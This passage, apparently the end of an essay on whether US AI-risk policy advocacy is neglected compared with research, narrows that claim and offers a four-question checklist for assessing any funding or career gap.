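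| Allowing for hidden work | None, and unseen advocates would weaken the case | Yes | 0 |

The pattern across the methods is more useful than a total score, which would be misleading because the methods measure different things and some of the sources influenced each other. Researchers probably outnumbered advocates in 2025, and plausibly still do. The evidence that an average new advocate would add more than an average new researcher is much weaker.

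The evidence better supports a narrower claim: the field seems short of experienced people who can explain catastrophic risks to congressional offices in both parties and turn ideas into bills. Employers report trouble finding people with government experience, tax law discourages foundations from paying for lobbying, and most of the new election money doesn't fund this work. A funder who accepted the original claim might have paid for more election advertising, which is probably no longer neglected.

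### A checklist for any candidate gap

The same four questions are worth asking before anyone funds work on a gap or changes jobs to fill it.

1. **Why is it empty?** Look for a reason unrelated to the value of the work, such as tax law, a security clearance or a lack of training. If there isn't one, find people who tried the work or decided against it, and ask them why. With advocacy, that means speaking to CAIP's former staff and also to funders who turned it down.

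2. **Who is about to enter?** Check recent grants, job adverts and new organisations, and ask funders what they plan to support next. ARI's job advert was an early sign of growth that a staff list from the same month would have missed.

3. **Would one more person help?** Ask the people who would use the work. Five congressional aides from each party could say whether they need another briefing, a draft bill or nothing at all. Check also that the new person would have enough colleagues to be effective, and ask someone who opposes the work how it could do harm.

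4. **When does the finding expire?** Write down a date and the events that would change the answer sooner. For US advocacy, a new Congress takes office in January 2027, and many of its members will be hiring staff. Lobbying reports for the first quarter are due in April, so that would be a sensible time to repeat the count.
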